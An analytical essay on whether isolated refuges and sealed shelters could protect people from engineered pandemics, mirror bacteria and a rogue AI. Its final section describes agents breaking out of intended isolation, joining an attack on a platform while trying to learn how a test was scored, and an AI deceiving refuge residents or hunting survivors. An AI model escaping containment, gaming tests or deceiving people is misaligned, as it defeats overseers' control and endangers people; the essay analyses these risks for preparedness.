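Without a vaccine or treatment, the benefit of delay depends on whether the pathogen dies out. If it does, a refuge that outlasts it escapes. If it persists outside, the average wait before a leak takes hold is 1/(*h*(1 − *q*)) months. At New Zealand's leak rate, this is one year with 90 per cent containment and ten years with 99 per cent. Rotuma's delay lasted about 35 years. Residents can live and raise children in that time, which may matter a great deal to them. But they still face the disease when the delay ends, and they may be less able to survive it than when they closed the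 border. About 87 per cent of Rotuma's people survived measles, enough for the community to carry on. If a pathogen killed nine in ten, a refuge of 100 would be left with about ten people.

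## Would distance protect people from an engineered pandemic?

The places that kept natural pandemics out were partly lucky. The disease started somewhere else and made people ill within days, so governments had warning, and nobody was trying to carry it to them. With an engineered pathogen, all of these advantages might be missing. Isolation should still work against a disease that passes only from person to person, because it cannot reach a community that no infected person enters. Distance helps if it keeps infected people away until the community closes itself to outsiders.

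Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, describe two kinds of pandemic that could bring down societies. A "Wildfire" pathogen kills more than a fifth of the people who fall ill, and each infected person would pass it to more than 5.5 others if nobody took precautions. A stealth pandemic infects most people before serious symptoms show. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, model similar "fast" and "silent" scenarios. They assume that the pathogen kills everyone it infects, though they are not confident that this is biologically possible. They chose extreme values as a safety margin, so the scenarios are more useful for finding where defences would fail than for judging how likely they are to fail.

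### Speed and the time to close a border

If one person catches a new disease and infections double every three days, 8 million people, or 0.1 per cent of the world, will have caught it after 69 days. Ten more doublings multiply that by about 1,000, so nearly everyone will have caught it 30 days later. The last few doublings would take longer, as the disease ran out of people to infect. A three-day doubling time is fast but not absurd. In their fast scenario, Patel and colleagues use 3.43 days, the estimated doubling time in China's Hubei province just after the lockdown of Wuhan.

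For a refuge, the important number is how many infected people arrive before it closes. If it receives *a* travellers a day, and they are as likely as anyone else to be infected, the average is

infected arrivals = *a* × *s* × 3/ln 2

Here *s* is the share of the world infected on the day the border closes. The last factor, about 4.3, accounts for the smaller numbers of infected people who arrived on earlier days. The table compares a country with 50,000 arrivals a day, about as many as Australia had before COVID-19, with an island that receives 1,000 a month.

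| What makes the border close | Day | People infected worldwide | Infected arrivals, busy country | Infected arrivals, remote island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that alarm officials after six weeks | 42 | 16,000 | 0.4 | 0.0003 |
| Detection when 0.1 per cent are infected | 69 | 8 million | 216 | 0.14 |
| Deaths that begin only after three months | 90 | 1.1 billion | 29,000 | 19 |

Waiting for deaths to reveal the outbreak works fairly well if the disease kills quickly and doctors recognise it. The busy country then has about a 64 per cent chance of having had no infected arrivals. If the first death comes after three months, even the remote island has already had about 19 infected arrivals. If it comes after more than 99 days, nearly everyone outside has caught the disease. Detection that does not depend on anyone falling ill would come on day 69 in every case, probably early enough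 for the remote island, which would have an 87 per cent chance of having had no infected arrivals.

Closing the border then would be much too late for the busy country. About 3,500 residents would already have the disease, including people the travellers had infected. New Zealand contained ten leaks in a year, but they came a few at a time and officials knew what to look for. A country with Australia's population would be only about nine days behind the rest of the world. To let in just one infected traveller on average, it would have to close 23 days earlier, when only about 37,000 people in the world had the disease.

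Delay makes the problem worse, because the number of infected arrivals doubles every three days and grows fivefold in a week. The University of Otago quotes Matt Boyd, who ranked the island refuges, as saying that the International Health Regulations do not generally support closing borders in a pandemic. Those rules are designed for threats that would not endanger humanity, and a government that followed them would lose time.

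With a still faster pathogen, even good monitoring gives little warning. Patel and colleagues use a doubling time of 1.6 days for an unchecked disease, based on China's outbreak after the country dropped its controls in December 2022. At that rate, the time for infections to grow from 0.1 per cent of people to nearly everyone falls from 30 days to 16. Vaccines could not arrive in time either. Gopal and colleagues point out that the Omicron variant infected about half of all Europeans within 100 days of its detection, while the first COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people. The American government aims to have enough vaccine for its residents within 130 days, which would still be too slow, though it would be an extraordinary achievement.

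A deadly disease that sweeps the world quickly has one advantage for a refuge that closes in time, because infected travellers stop coming sooner.

### A long silent period

HIV is the natural comparison for a stealth pandemic. Without treatment, it usually takes eight to ten years to cause AIDS, and many people notice little or nothing when they first catch it. The virus was spreading by 1959 at the latest, according to Patel and colleagues, but doctors first reported an unusual cluster of cases in 1981. HIV passes between people slowly, through sex and blood, whereas the fear is of a virus with a similar delay that spreads through the air.

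Gopal and colleagues considered HIV, tuberculosis and several viruses that lie dormant for decades, and found no natural pathogen that can both infect most people within ten years and later kill or disable a large share of them. Patel and colleagues are uncertain whether infections could double every 1.6 days without making anyone ill, though they know of no reason why this would be impossible. In their model, such a disease infects half of all Americans by day 44.

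If a place closed its border against such a disease only when deaths appeared, the infection would already be inside. Most of the isolation that worked during COVID-19 began after a warning. Antarctic stations stopped receiving visitors and Pitcairn's council acted because they knew a dangerous virus was spreading. In a stealth pandemic, nobody would have that reason to isolate. A small island with ten visitors a year would receive 30 in three years, and by the end nearly all new arrivals might be infected.

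A permanently staffed refuge would do no better if it replaced its crew every year or so, as Jebari proposes. If the illness took eight years to appear, the refuge would have replaced its crew about eight times before anyone outside died of it, and a few weeks of quarantine would not have detected any infected crew members. Without a test for the infection, only a community that had admitted nobody since before the release would be safe.

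Such a test depends on finding the pathogen first. The usual proposal is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for particular known germs. A computer then searches for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from day to day. Patel and colleagues suggest sampling wastewater from aircraft at ten major airports and taking nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day. They aim to detect a pathogen before 1 per cent of Americans have caught it. If infections doubled every 1.6 days, a pathogen found when 2.4 per cent of people were infected would have infected half the population a week later.

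RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* also found that environmental monitoring improved detection more than the other strategies it compared. The advantage over watching for symptoms shrank when most infected people had them, so environmental monitoring adds most against diseases that border checks would otherwise miss. But the sampling has to include healthy people. Britain has announced a sequencing scheme for hospital patients with suspected severe respiratory infections, which would be a poor way to find a disease that had not yet made anyone severely ill.

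Detecting the pathogen might not lead a government to act. Gopal and colleagues ask whether politicians would take costly measures when nobody was in hospital and only scientists were worried. They think action is more likely if the genome makes it obvious that someone meant to cause harm, because experts could then agree within days. Even so, an island would be closing its border against an illness its residents could not see, perhaps for years.

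A refuge would also have to find out who was already infected. Patel and colleagues assume, based on US government goals, that laboratories could run tens of thousands of general-purpose tests a day within a week and would have a test specific to the pathogen within 30 days. At 50,000 tests a day, testing everyone in New Zealand once would take more than three months. Pitcairn could test its 31 residents in a morning, if it had the equipment. Small refuges have an advantage here, and a closed refuge could routinely test each newcomer even before any alarm was raised.

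One advantage of the long delay is that scientists who detected the pathogen early would have years to find a treatment before most infected people fell ill. Gopal and colleagues expect societies to collapse only if too many people are infected and no treatment comes in time. A refuge would be a second hedge in case the research failed.

### Release in many places at once

A natural pandemic normally starts in one place, and the outbreak there gives other regions warning. American Samoa, for example, began its quarantine in November 1918, after influenza had spread through much of the Pacific. An attacker could start a pandemic in several travel hubs at once, which would remove much of that warning and leave no single region for other countries to block.

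Multiple release would most hurt countries that wait for deaths before closing their borders. In the three-day example, a pandemic that began with 1,000 infections instead of one would skip ten doublings and run 30 days ahead. By day 42, when deaths raised the alarm in the first row of the table, 16 million people would have caught the disease instead of 16,000, and the busy country would have had about 440 infected arrivals instead of 0.4. A border that closed on detection at 0.1 per cent would close 30 days earlier and still have about 216, because it would close at the same share of the world infected. Multiple release therefore strengthens the case for monitoring over waiting for deaths.

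One of the releases could happen inside the refuge. Australia and New Zealand have large international airports, and a government there could not assume that its first case had spread from abroad in the ordinary way. The threat is greater for open refuges, which are valuable because they are ordinary places with many people and much traffic. A bunker with a fixed crew would be harder to attack, especially if it were secret.

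An attacker might also release more than one pathogen, which Boyd describes as the worst case. Each would need its own test and vaccine, so a refuge waiting for vaccines would have to wait for the last one. Quarantine would have to be long enough for the slowest disease, and a disease with a long silent period could go unnoticed while everyone focused on a faster one.

### Spread by animals

Closing a border to travellers would not stop a pathogen that animals also carry, as H5N1 bird flu showed in 2026. But distance can delay such a pathogen for years, far longer than it would delay a disease carried by people on aircraft.

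How well distance protects people depends heavily on which animals carry the disease. The sea would keep out a disease of land mammals as long as nobody shipped the animals in, but it wouldn't keep out a disease of seabirds. A sealed building would protect people from a seabird disease better than a remote beach, because its occupants could keep birds out.

Beckstead mentions that an engineered pandemic might reach even the most isolated peoples through animals or the wider environment. That is a reason to worry, but such a pathogen would need to spread well in widespread animals, pass easily from them to people and kill nearly everyone it infected. H5N1 spreads well in such animals but does not pass easily to people.

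### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

Gopal and colleagues are mainly concerned with the collapse of societies, which could happen long before everyone died. If too many of the workers who provide food, water, power and law enforcement died or stayed at home out of fear, others would have to leave home to find supplies, spreading the disease further. Gopal and colleagues estimate that the loss of industrial fertiliser alone would starve 3 billion people. But a Wildfire pathogen that killed a fifth of the people it infected would leave billions alive, so humanity's survival would not depend on a refuge.

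Extinction is much harder to cause. Beckstead thinks it would be "extremely challenging" for any pandemic to leave the people in a purpose-built refuge as the sole survivors. He quotes the immunologist Peter Doherty, who argues that humanity survived smallpox, tuberculosis and plague without modern science. That record is reassuring about natural disease, but it is weak evidence about a pathogen designed to kill. Beckstead's stronger point is that infecting isolated peoples would take a special effort.

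A RAND study of whether AI could deliberately exterminate humanity reached a similar view. Michael Vermeer, who led it, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be reaching communities that "would inevitably isolate themselves when faced with a species-ending pandemic".

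In Vermeer's example, about one person in 10,000 would survive, and the survivors would be scattered everywhere. A large refuge could therefore still succeed even if the pathogen got in. In an infected bunker with 100 residents, most likely nobody would survive. An infected country of 5 million would have about 500 survivors, several times the 100 that Hanson assumed humanity needs, though they would have to find one another.

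Vermeer's obstacle is also weaker than it sounds, because people isolate themselves only from dangers they know about. In a stealth pandemic, remote towns and islands would keep receiving visitors until it was too late. The only remaining obstacle would be the much smaller number of people who have almost no contact with outsiders in normal times.

RAND's *The New Bioweapons* cites COVID-19 as evidence against relying on remoteness, since the virus reached Antarctic stations and isolated Amazonian tribes without anyone trying to send it there. This shows how far ordinary contact can carry a disease, but it is weaker evidence about a deadlier one, because people kept travelling to these places during a pandemic that most of them expected to survive.

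Deliberate targeting is a more serious objection. Beckstead accepts that someone who wanted to kill everyone could fly over isolated peoples and infect them, without waiting for a traveller to carry the disease there by chance. The main effect of distance would then be to make the attack harder. The attacker would have to find every group and reach each one separately, which would be difficult to do before the main release without attracting attention. Afterwards, the attacker would need aircraft, fuel and loyal helpers in a collapsing world. Many small, scattered communities may therefore protect humanity better than one very distant refuge, which would be an obvious first target if it were famous.

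Few people would want to kill everyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons and killed people with nerve gas, is a standard example of a group with near-apocalyptic aims. But according to *Extinction of the human species*, it hoped to wipe out everyone except its own several thousand members, so even complete success would have left survivors.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND was wrong to test whether a single blow could kill everyone, because an attacker who gained control of the world could deal with the survivors later, over any length of time. The group compares this to the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. The objection is strong if the attacker outlasts the pandemic and remains powerful, as a rogue AI might.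 It is much weaker for a terrorist group, which would depend on the same food, fuel and hospitals as its victims.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the primary cause of extinction, and its author knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible path. For engineered pathogens, it reports that the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the chance of full extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Even so, the first factor in the benefit formula, the chance that everyone outside dies or cannot recover, remains very uncertain.

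The review suggests that extinction may be most plausible when one or more pathogens combine with other factors, such as famine or war. In that case, a refuge could keep the disease out for years and still face the other threats killing survivors outside. An island refuge would therefore also need to be able to feed and defend itself.

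## Could sealed shelters protect people from organisms that live in the environment?

Distance and border controls protect people from a disease that arrives with travellers, but they would do much less against a deadly organism that could live and multiply in soil, water and dust. Tetanus bacteria already live in soil, so someone alone on an island can catch tetanus from a dirty cut. A more dangerous organism of this kind could reach an island on a migrating bird or in dust, which winds sometimes carry from Australia to New Zealand. Once it was growing in the island's soil, contact tracing and lockdowns could not stamp it out, so the containment probability would be close to zero. It would also persist after killing the people outside, so people in a refuge could not outlast it and would need a barrier against the outside air.

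### The warning about mirror bacteria

Among organisms that could live in the environment, mirror bacteria worry researchers most, though they do not yet exist. Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all its chiral molecules reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so mirror bacteria will exist only if people make them.

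In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some had long hoped to create them, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by shape, and a receptor that fits a molecule on an ordinary bacterium may not fit its mirror image, so the body might notice mirror bacteria late and respond weakly. Ordinary bacteria often get through small gaps in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply in people, animals and plants without any special ability to cause disease.

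Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Animals could spread the bacteria, which might persist in the environment and repeatedly infect people and crops. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" deadly infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They think new drugs and resistant crops could prevent only part of the harm, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

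### What critics dispute

Much of the dispute is about whether mirror bacteria could find enough food, because many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington expects them to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling in which natural cells outcompete them in the wild. Adamala and colleagues argue that many environments contain enough nutrients without handedness for common bacteria to grow. Mirror bacteria might also spread despite growing poorly if few things killed them. Defenders of the warning cite a model in which mirror bacteria invade under a wide range of conditions once it accounts for ordinary bacteria killed by microbial warfare.

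The immune argument is uncertain too. A critic cited by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) objected that the warning neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that might help. Some common antibiotics, such as trimethoprim, have no handedness and should still work. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that the immunologist Timothy Hand was at first unworried because the body can make antibodies against any shape. Hand changed his mind after considering that immune cells must first detect the invader, using receptors that are themselves handed.

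No mirror bacterium exists yet, so nobody can settle these questions by observing one. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop at which scientists were still asking whether such an organism could survive in nature, whether predators would eat it and how quickly an immune system would react. Experiments with mirror molecules could answer some of these questions without creating a living mirror organism.

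The warning depends on a chain of plausible steps, and the outcome could be much milder if any of them is weak, for example if the organisms grow poorly outdoors. But Ornes reports that the Stanford microbiologist David Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in it, hoping they would, and none did.

### Policy in 2026

As of September 2026, nobody had made a self-replicating mirror organism, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports expert estimates that making one will take another 10 to 30 years. AI might shorten this, though current models have little data on mirror molecules to learn from. Some of the scientists behind the warning write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped.

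That restraint is mostly voluntary. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement in 2025 opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on red lines in *Mirror Life*. Scientists still disagree about which related research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting medicines.

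In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that prevention must come first because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They advise the United States to treat countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies" and to avoid actions that could make other countries suspicious. A large shelter programme might raise such suspicion, because it could look like preparation for using mirror life as a weapon.

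### How a sealed shelter would work

Ulrik Horn, who has worked on shelters for more than two years and started a company to make them, proposes a plastic bubble inflated with filtered air. To calculate how clean the air would have to be, he assumes that mirror bacteria could be as common all year as the highest concentration of microbes he found in outdoor air, about 10 million per cubic metre during dust storms. Four people needing 160 cubic metres of fresh air a day would use about 58,000 cubic metres in a year, which Horn rounds up to 100,000. That much air would contain a trillion bacteria. He also assumes that a single bacterium getting in would kill everyone. To keep the chance of that to 1 per cent over the year, the shelter could let through only one bacterium in 100 trillion.

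Engineers measure such reductions in logs. Each log is a tenfold cut in the number of particles that get through, so three logs is a thousandfold cut. If a share *p* of the particles gets through, the log reduction is −log₁₀(*p*). Horn's target is 14 logs.

A HEPA filter, the type used in hospitals and good air purifiers, stops 99.97 per cent of particles of about 0.3 micrometres, which are the hardest size to catch. It lets through a share of 0.0003, which is a reduction of about 3.5 logs. If air passes through four such filters in series, and they fail independently of one another, the shares multiply and the logs add up:

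0.0003⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 14 logs

The best evidence that air filtration works comes from Cold War plants that had to keep plutonium dust out of the air they released. In tests at Los Alamos, filters in series achieved a 12-log (trillionfold) reduction on average and a 10-log reduction in the worst case. Horn thinks 14 logs is achievable, and the two-log gap between his figure and the measured average matters a great deal under his assumptions.

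| Log reduction | Bacteria entering in a year, on average | Chance that at least one enters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Nearly 100 per cent |
| 12 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 14 | 0.01 | 1 per cent |

His assumptions may be far too pessimistic. If mirror bacteria were on average a thousandth as common as microbes in a dust storm, 11 logs would meet the same standard.

The airflow, however, looks too low. A person breathes out roughly half a cubic metre of carbon dioxide a day, so supplying 40 cubic metres of fresh air per person per day would leave the shelter's air at more than 1 per cent carbon dioxide, over twice the usual workplace limit. Tripling the airflow would fix this and require only about half a log more filtering.

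A fan keeps the air pressure inside the bubble higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole. Horn calculates that a particle has practically no chance of drifting in against this flow through a hole half a millimetre wide, though he has found no experiments that test this at the level he needs. Strong gusts of wind can overcome the pressure, so he would put the bubble inside a garage, barn or warehouse. People would enter through an airlock, a small chamber with two doors that never open at the same time, so the main room keeps its pressure.

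Water is harder to clean than air. Horn expects that water near rotting carcasses could contain 100 million bacteria per millilitre. Heating might reduce that by 10 logs (a factor of 10 billion), which would still leave about ten bacteria per litre. He therefore recommends drawing water from old aquifers, which surface water can take more than a century to reach. His plan relies mainly on long-lasting food stores, with some indoor plants for vitamins. Electricity would come from the public grid if workers could keep it running, and otherwise from solar panels, batteries and a propane generator.

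Horn's list of materials for six people, including food and power, totals 46,400 dollars, or about 7,700 dollars each. He rounds this to 10,000 dollars per person, excluding labour and company costs. At that price, the 2 billion dollars that Jebari's underground refuge for 150 people might cost would buy materials for 200,000 people. This comparison makes the bubble look better than it should, because Jebari wanted a refuge that could produce food for decades, while Horn's filter calculation covers one year.

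### Air that bypasses the filters

The figure of 14 logs applies only to air that passes through the filters. If a share *f* of the incoming air bypasses them all, the share of particles that gets in is about *f* + 0.0003⁴. To meet Horn's standard, *f* has to stay below about 10⁻¹⁴, or one cubic millimetre of unfiltered outside air a year. A litre of outside air would carry 10,000 bacteria at his assumed concentration.

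Air can leak past a filter through a poor seal. Horn puts the fan at the inner end of the filter duct, which lies inside the shelter, so a hole in the duct would draw in clean air from the room. This does not stop dirty air from slipping around the edge of a filter to the next stage. If a builder fitted the same poor gasket to all four filters, and each let 1 per cent of the air past, together they would provide about 8 logs of removal instead of 14. Because the filters would share a defect, multiplying their ratings would overstate the protection.

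A large tear could let air out faster than the fan replaced it. A power cut would stop the fan, and bacteria could then enter through small holes that had been harmless. Extra filters would not help with either problem. Suppose that a shelter had a 1 per cent chance each year of letting a bacterium through its filters, and a 10 per cent chance of a tear or power cut that let one in. A fifth filter would reduce the total risk only from about 11 per cent to 10 per cent.

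Horn's answers are backup power, certified ducts and the tear-resistant plastics used in bubble hotels. He says he is not aiming for near-perfect reliability and would call it a success if 70 per cent of units worked in a crisis. That would be acceptable for many small shelters, which would fail separately unless they shared a design fault. But as one critic pointed out, the 70 per cent figure means little without saying how long the shelters must work. Lasting a few months is much easier than lasting several years.

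### Objections to the design

Critics have raised several problems that better filters would not solve:

- **Food.** Stored food runs out, and mirror bacteria might be destroying crops outside. One critic considers the damage to food supplies a greater threat than direct infection. Horn accepts that food is not fully solved and is probably harder than water.
- **Trips outside.** Residents would have to go out for supplies and repairs. The best suits Horn found cut exposure by a factor of about 50,000, or 4.7 logs. At his dust-storm concentration, someone outside for an hour would still breathe in about 170 bacteria. Horn suggests that an hour outside needs only 7 logs, but his own 1 per cent standard would require about 9. He proposes sterilised transfer tunnels like those that laboratories use for germ-free mice, and vehicles fitted with small shelters. These would help with moving between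 clean places, but not with repairing a water pump in a field.
- **Mass production.** A critic argued that manufacturers would have to make the parts by the million, and people would have to use them in real conditions, before anyone could rely on them. Horn replies that most of the parts are already on sale and that even tens of thousands of units could matter. It is unclear who would pay for them before a crisis.
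- **Testing.** People and their surroundings are full of bacteria, so finding some inside a shelter would not show that it had leaked. Horn would test the basic design first and then check that each unit met its specification. A test with marked particles could get round the contamination problem, but a direct test of 14 logs would have to release more than 100 trillion of them. Testing each filter separately is easy, but adding up the results assumes the independence that is in doubt.

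The testing problem is probably the most serious, because it means nobody can tell whether a shelter provides 14 logs of protection or 8. Horn argues that the existing evidence from filters and cleanrooms would justify using the shelters untested in an emergency. That is reasonable if the alternative is staying in the open, but the evidence is a weak basis for counting on the shelters in advance.

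### Sealing ordinary buildings

With a few weeks' warning, people might try to seal the buildings they already have. A household would blow in filtered air fast enough to keep the indoor pressure about 25 pascals higher than outside. The main difficulty is that ordinary houses are leaky. Contractors measure leakage as the airflow a fan needs to hold a pressure difference of 50 pascals. An average unimproved house in the north-eastern United States needs about 6,800 cubic metres an hour, and holding 25 pascals would take roughly 4,300.

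The fans in American furnaces and air conditioners move about 1,400 to 3,400 cubic meters of air per hour. Thorough sealing typically cuts leaks by a quarter to a third, which lowers the required airflow to just within the capacity of the strongest fans, though dense filters would slow them down. Other households could seal off a few rooms. The tightest European houses leak a fifth as much or less but have much weaker fans.

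Proponents hope that improvised methods could achieve 3 to 5 logs. At Horn's dust-storm concentration, air cleaned by 5 logs would still contain 100 bacteria per cubic metre, and each person would breathe in about 2,000 a day. That protection would fail if a single bacterium were enough to kill. It might save many people if the outdoor air were much cleaner than Horn's figure, or if the body could fight off small doses, but nobody knows whether either is true. The same measures would protect far better against an ordinary airborne disease.

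### Evidence from real shelters

David Vetter was born in Texas in 1971 without a working immune system, so ordinary microbes threatened him much as mirror bacteria might threaten everyone. He lived for 12 years in sterile plastic enclosures with filtered air, and his carers sterilised everything that went in. NASA made him a suit for going outside, but he used it only a few times. He died in 1984 after a bone marrow transplant from his sister, whose marrow carried a dormant virus that tests had missed.

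His case is good evidence that a person can live behind plastic and filters for years, but it also shows that one hidden infection can defeat those precautions. He was only one child, supported by a hospital, trained staff and a working economy. Residents of a sealed shelter in a dying world would have to provide their own medical care and supplies.

Switzerland and Finland come closest to sheltering people on a large scale. Their civil defence shelters could hold both countries' populations, about 0.2 per cent of the world's people, which shows that a rich country can provide protected space for everyone if it spreads the cost over decades. The shelters are designed to withstand bombs and biological and chemical attack, but not to keep out every bacterium for years, and they would protect people only while the food lasted.

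About 15 million survivors would be far more than the 100 that Hanson assumed humanity needs. But they could not stay inside for long, and mirror bacteria would still be in the soil when they came out. They would then need drugs and resistant crops to survive, and Adamala and colleagues think these might give limited or local protection. If scientists had not developed the drugs and crops beforehand, they would have to do so in laboratories as well sealed as the shelters.

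## Would a refuge protect people from a rogue AI?

Unlike an organism, a rogue AI spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. It harms people only through what it then does, such as steering weapons, releasing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. A refuge can keep the software off its computers, or have no computers, but that gives its people no special protection against a drone or a pathogen.

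### Keeping the software out

The strictest way to protect a computer is an air gap, meaning no connection to any other network. Air gaps have failed because people carry things across them. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at an American base in the Middle East, and the malicious program on it got into classified networks. The Pentagon needed more than a year to clean them. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, and Stuxnet probably came in on a USB drive.

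The people who carried these drives resemble the quarantine workers who took COVID-19 home. But quarantining devices would not help, because an infected laptop stays infected however long it is isolated. A refuge would have to refuse new devices or erase them. A hostile program could also be inside the refuge from the start, in the controller of a pump or a solar panel, much as a new crew member might bring in a silent infection.

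In other ways software is easier to keep out than disease. A refuge needs people, but it can do without most computers. Programs cannot run on hand pumps or simple switches. A large AI model needs racks of specialised chips, so it could not run on a small refuge's few machines, but a smaller program it wrote to cause damage could. Ulrik Horn's plastic bubble, which needs little more than a fan and filters, would be fairly easy to protect in this way. Jebari's underground refuge, with its small nuclear reactor, would be harder.

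Isolating programs on connected computers is much less reliable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) communicated in July 2026 although the company had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a developer can be wrong about whether its own systems are isolated, but it is not evidence about machines with a true air gap. It is also not an example of an AI trying to harm people, because the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers do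 not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

Residents of a refuge with no computers would probably still want a radio, to learn what was happening outside and when they could leave. An AI could use the radio to deceive them, for example by imitating a government announcement that the danger was over. They could agree beforehand to ignore all messages, but then they would have to find out for themselves whether it was safe to leave.

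### An AI that looks for survivors

Beckstead explains in only two sentences why runaway AI is an "overkill" case. The argument works only if the AI is far stronger than the survivors, wants all of them dead, and keeps acting until they are. If all three conditions hold, it is hard to see how a refuge could help. The dispute is about how likely all three are to be true at once.

RAND's 2025 study of AI and extinction examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Its starting hypothesis was that people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for any AI to wipe out. The study's analysis of nuclear weapons did not overturn that hypothesis. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads.

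Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to adopt that objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough, and keep running without people to maintain it. It would need the last because killing the remaining survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. The team thinks an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, though Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build one with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. According to The Sociable, the report judged in May 2025 that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself at the time, but AI has become much more capable since.

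The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an attacker in control of the world could deal with survivors later. This objection is strongest when the attacker is an AI, because an AI would probably never lose that control. A refuge that could hold out for ten years would then have to hold out indefinitely. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* suggests that an AI could order some people to kill others, or trick a few people into building weapons.

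A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are *N* hidden refuges and that an AI has a chance *r* of finding and destroying each one in any year. If the refuges are independent of one another, the chance that at least one is left after *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ)ᴺ

The table uses invented values of 100 refuges and a 10 per cent chance a year.

| Years of searching | Chance that a given refuge is left | Chance that at least one of 100 is left |
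|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent |
| 50 | 0.5 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 100 | 0.003 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

Building ten times as many refuges would add only about 22 years. Those years could still matter a lot to the people inside, who might live out much of their lives, but they would preserve humanity only if something stopped the AI in the meantime. Assuming that each refuge is found independently is also generous, because one good search method could find most of them at once.

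A refuge would need secrecy above all against an AI of this kind, and secrecy is hard to keep when contractors have to build the refuge. Beckstead describes Project Greek Island, a top secret bunker for the US Congress underneath a resort in West Virginia, which a journalist exposed in the early 1990s. He reasonably takes this as a sign that other bunkers may remain off the public record, but an AI might be able to find bunkers that journalists have missed by reading construction invoices, private messages and satellite images. Commercial shelters would be even easier to find. One American company, Radius Engineering, had built 1,100 of them by 2010, and its customer list would presumably show where they are. An underground refuge's waste heat could also reveal its location, especially if it grew food under lamps.

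Distance would make the search harder, but it has not always been enough to deter one. Turchin and Green mention that Germany used remote islands as secret bases in the Second World War, and that the Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen, an almost empty island in the southern Indian Ocean, to check whether Germans were hiding there. A rogue AI could similarly find it worthwhile to send a drone to check a remote refuge.

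An AI might also kill people without finding them. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of certain potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, would make the whole planet too hot to live on, and that these gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Turchin and Green are more hopeful, suggesting that high plateaus and mountainous polar islands might remain habitable even if the planet were some 45 °C hotter. If Vermeer is right, even a remote and secret refuge would need sealed, cooled living space for centuries.

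### Weaker or less determined AIs

Many dangerous AIs might not satisfy all three premises. Turchin and Green describe a "mutiny" of military robots, in which a large drone army receives a wrong command or catches a computer virus and attacks people indiscriminately. People on a remote island with no robots could survive until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. Distance would provide most of the protection, since short-range drones could not reach the island, and some air and sea defences would make it safer still. But a drone army with limited range and ammunition would probably leave many people alive elsewhere too, so a refuge would save its residents but make little difference to whether humanity survived.

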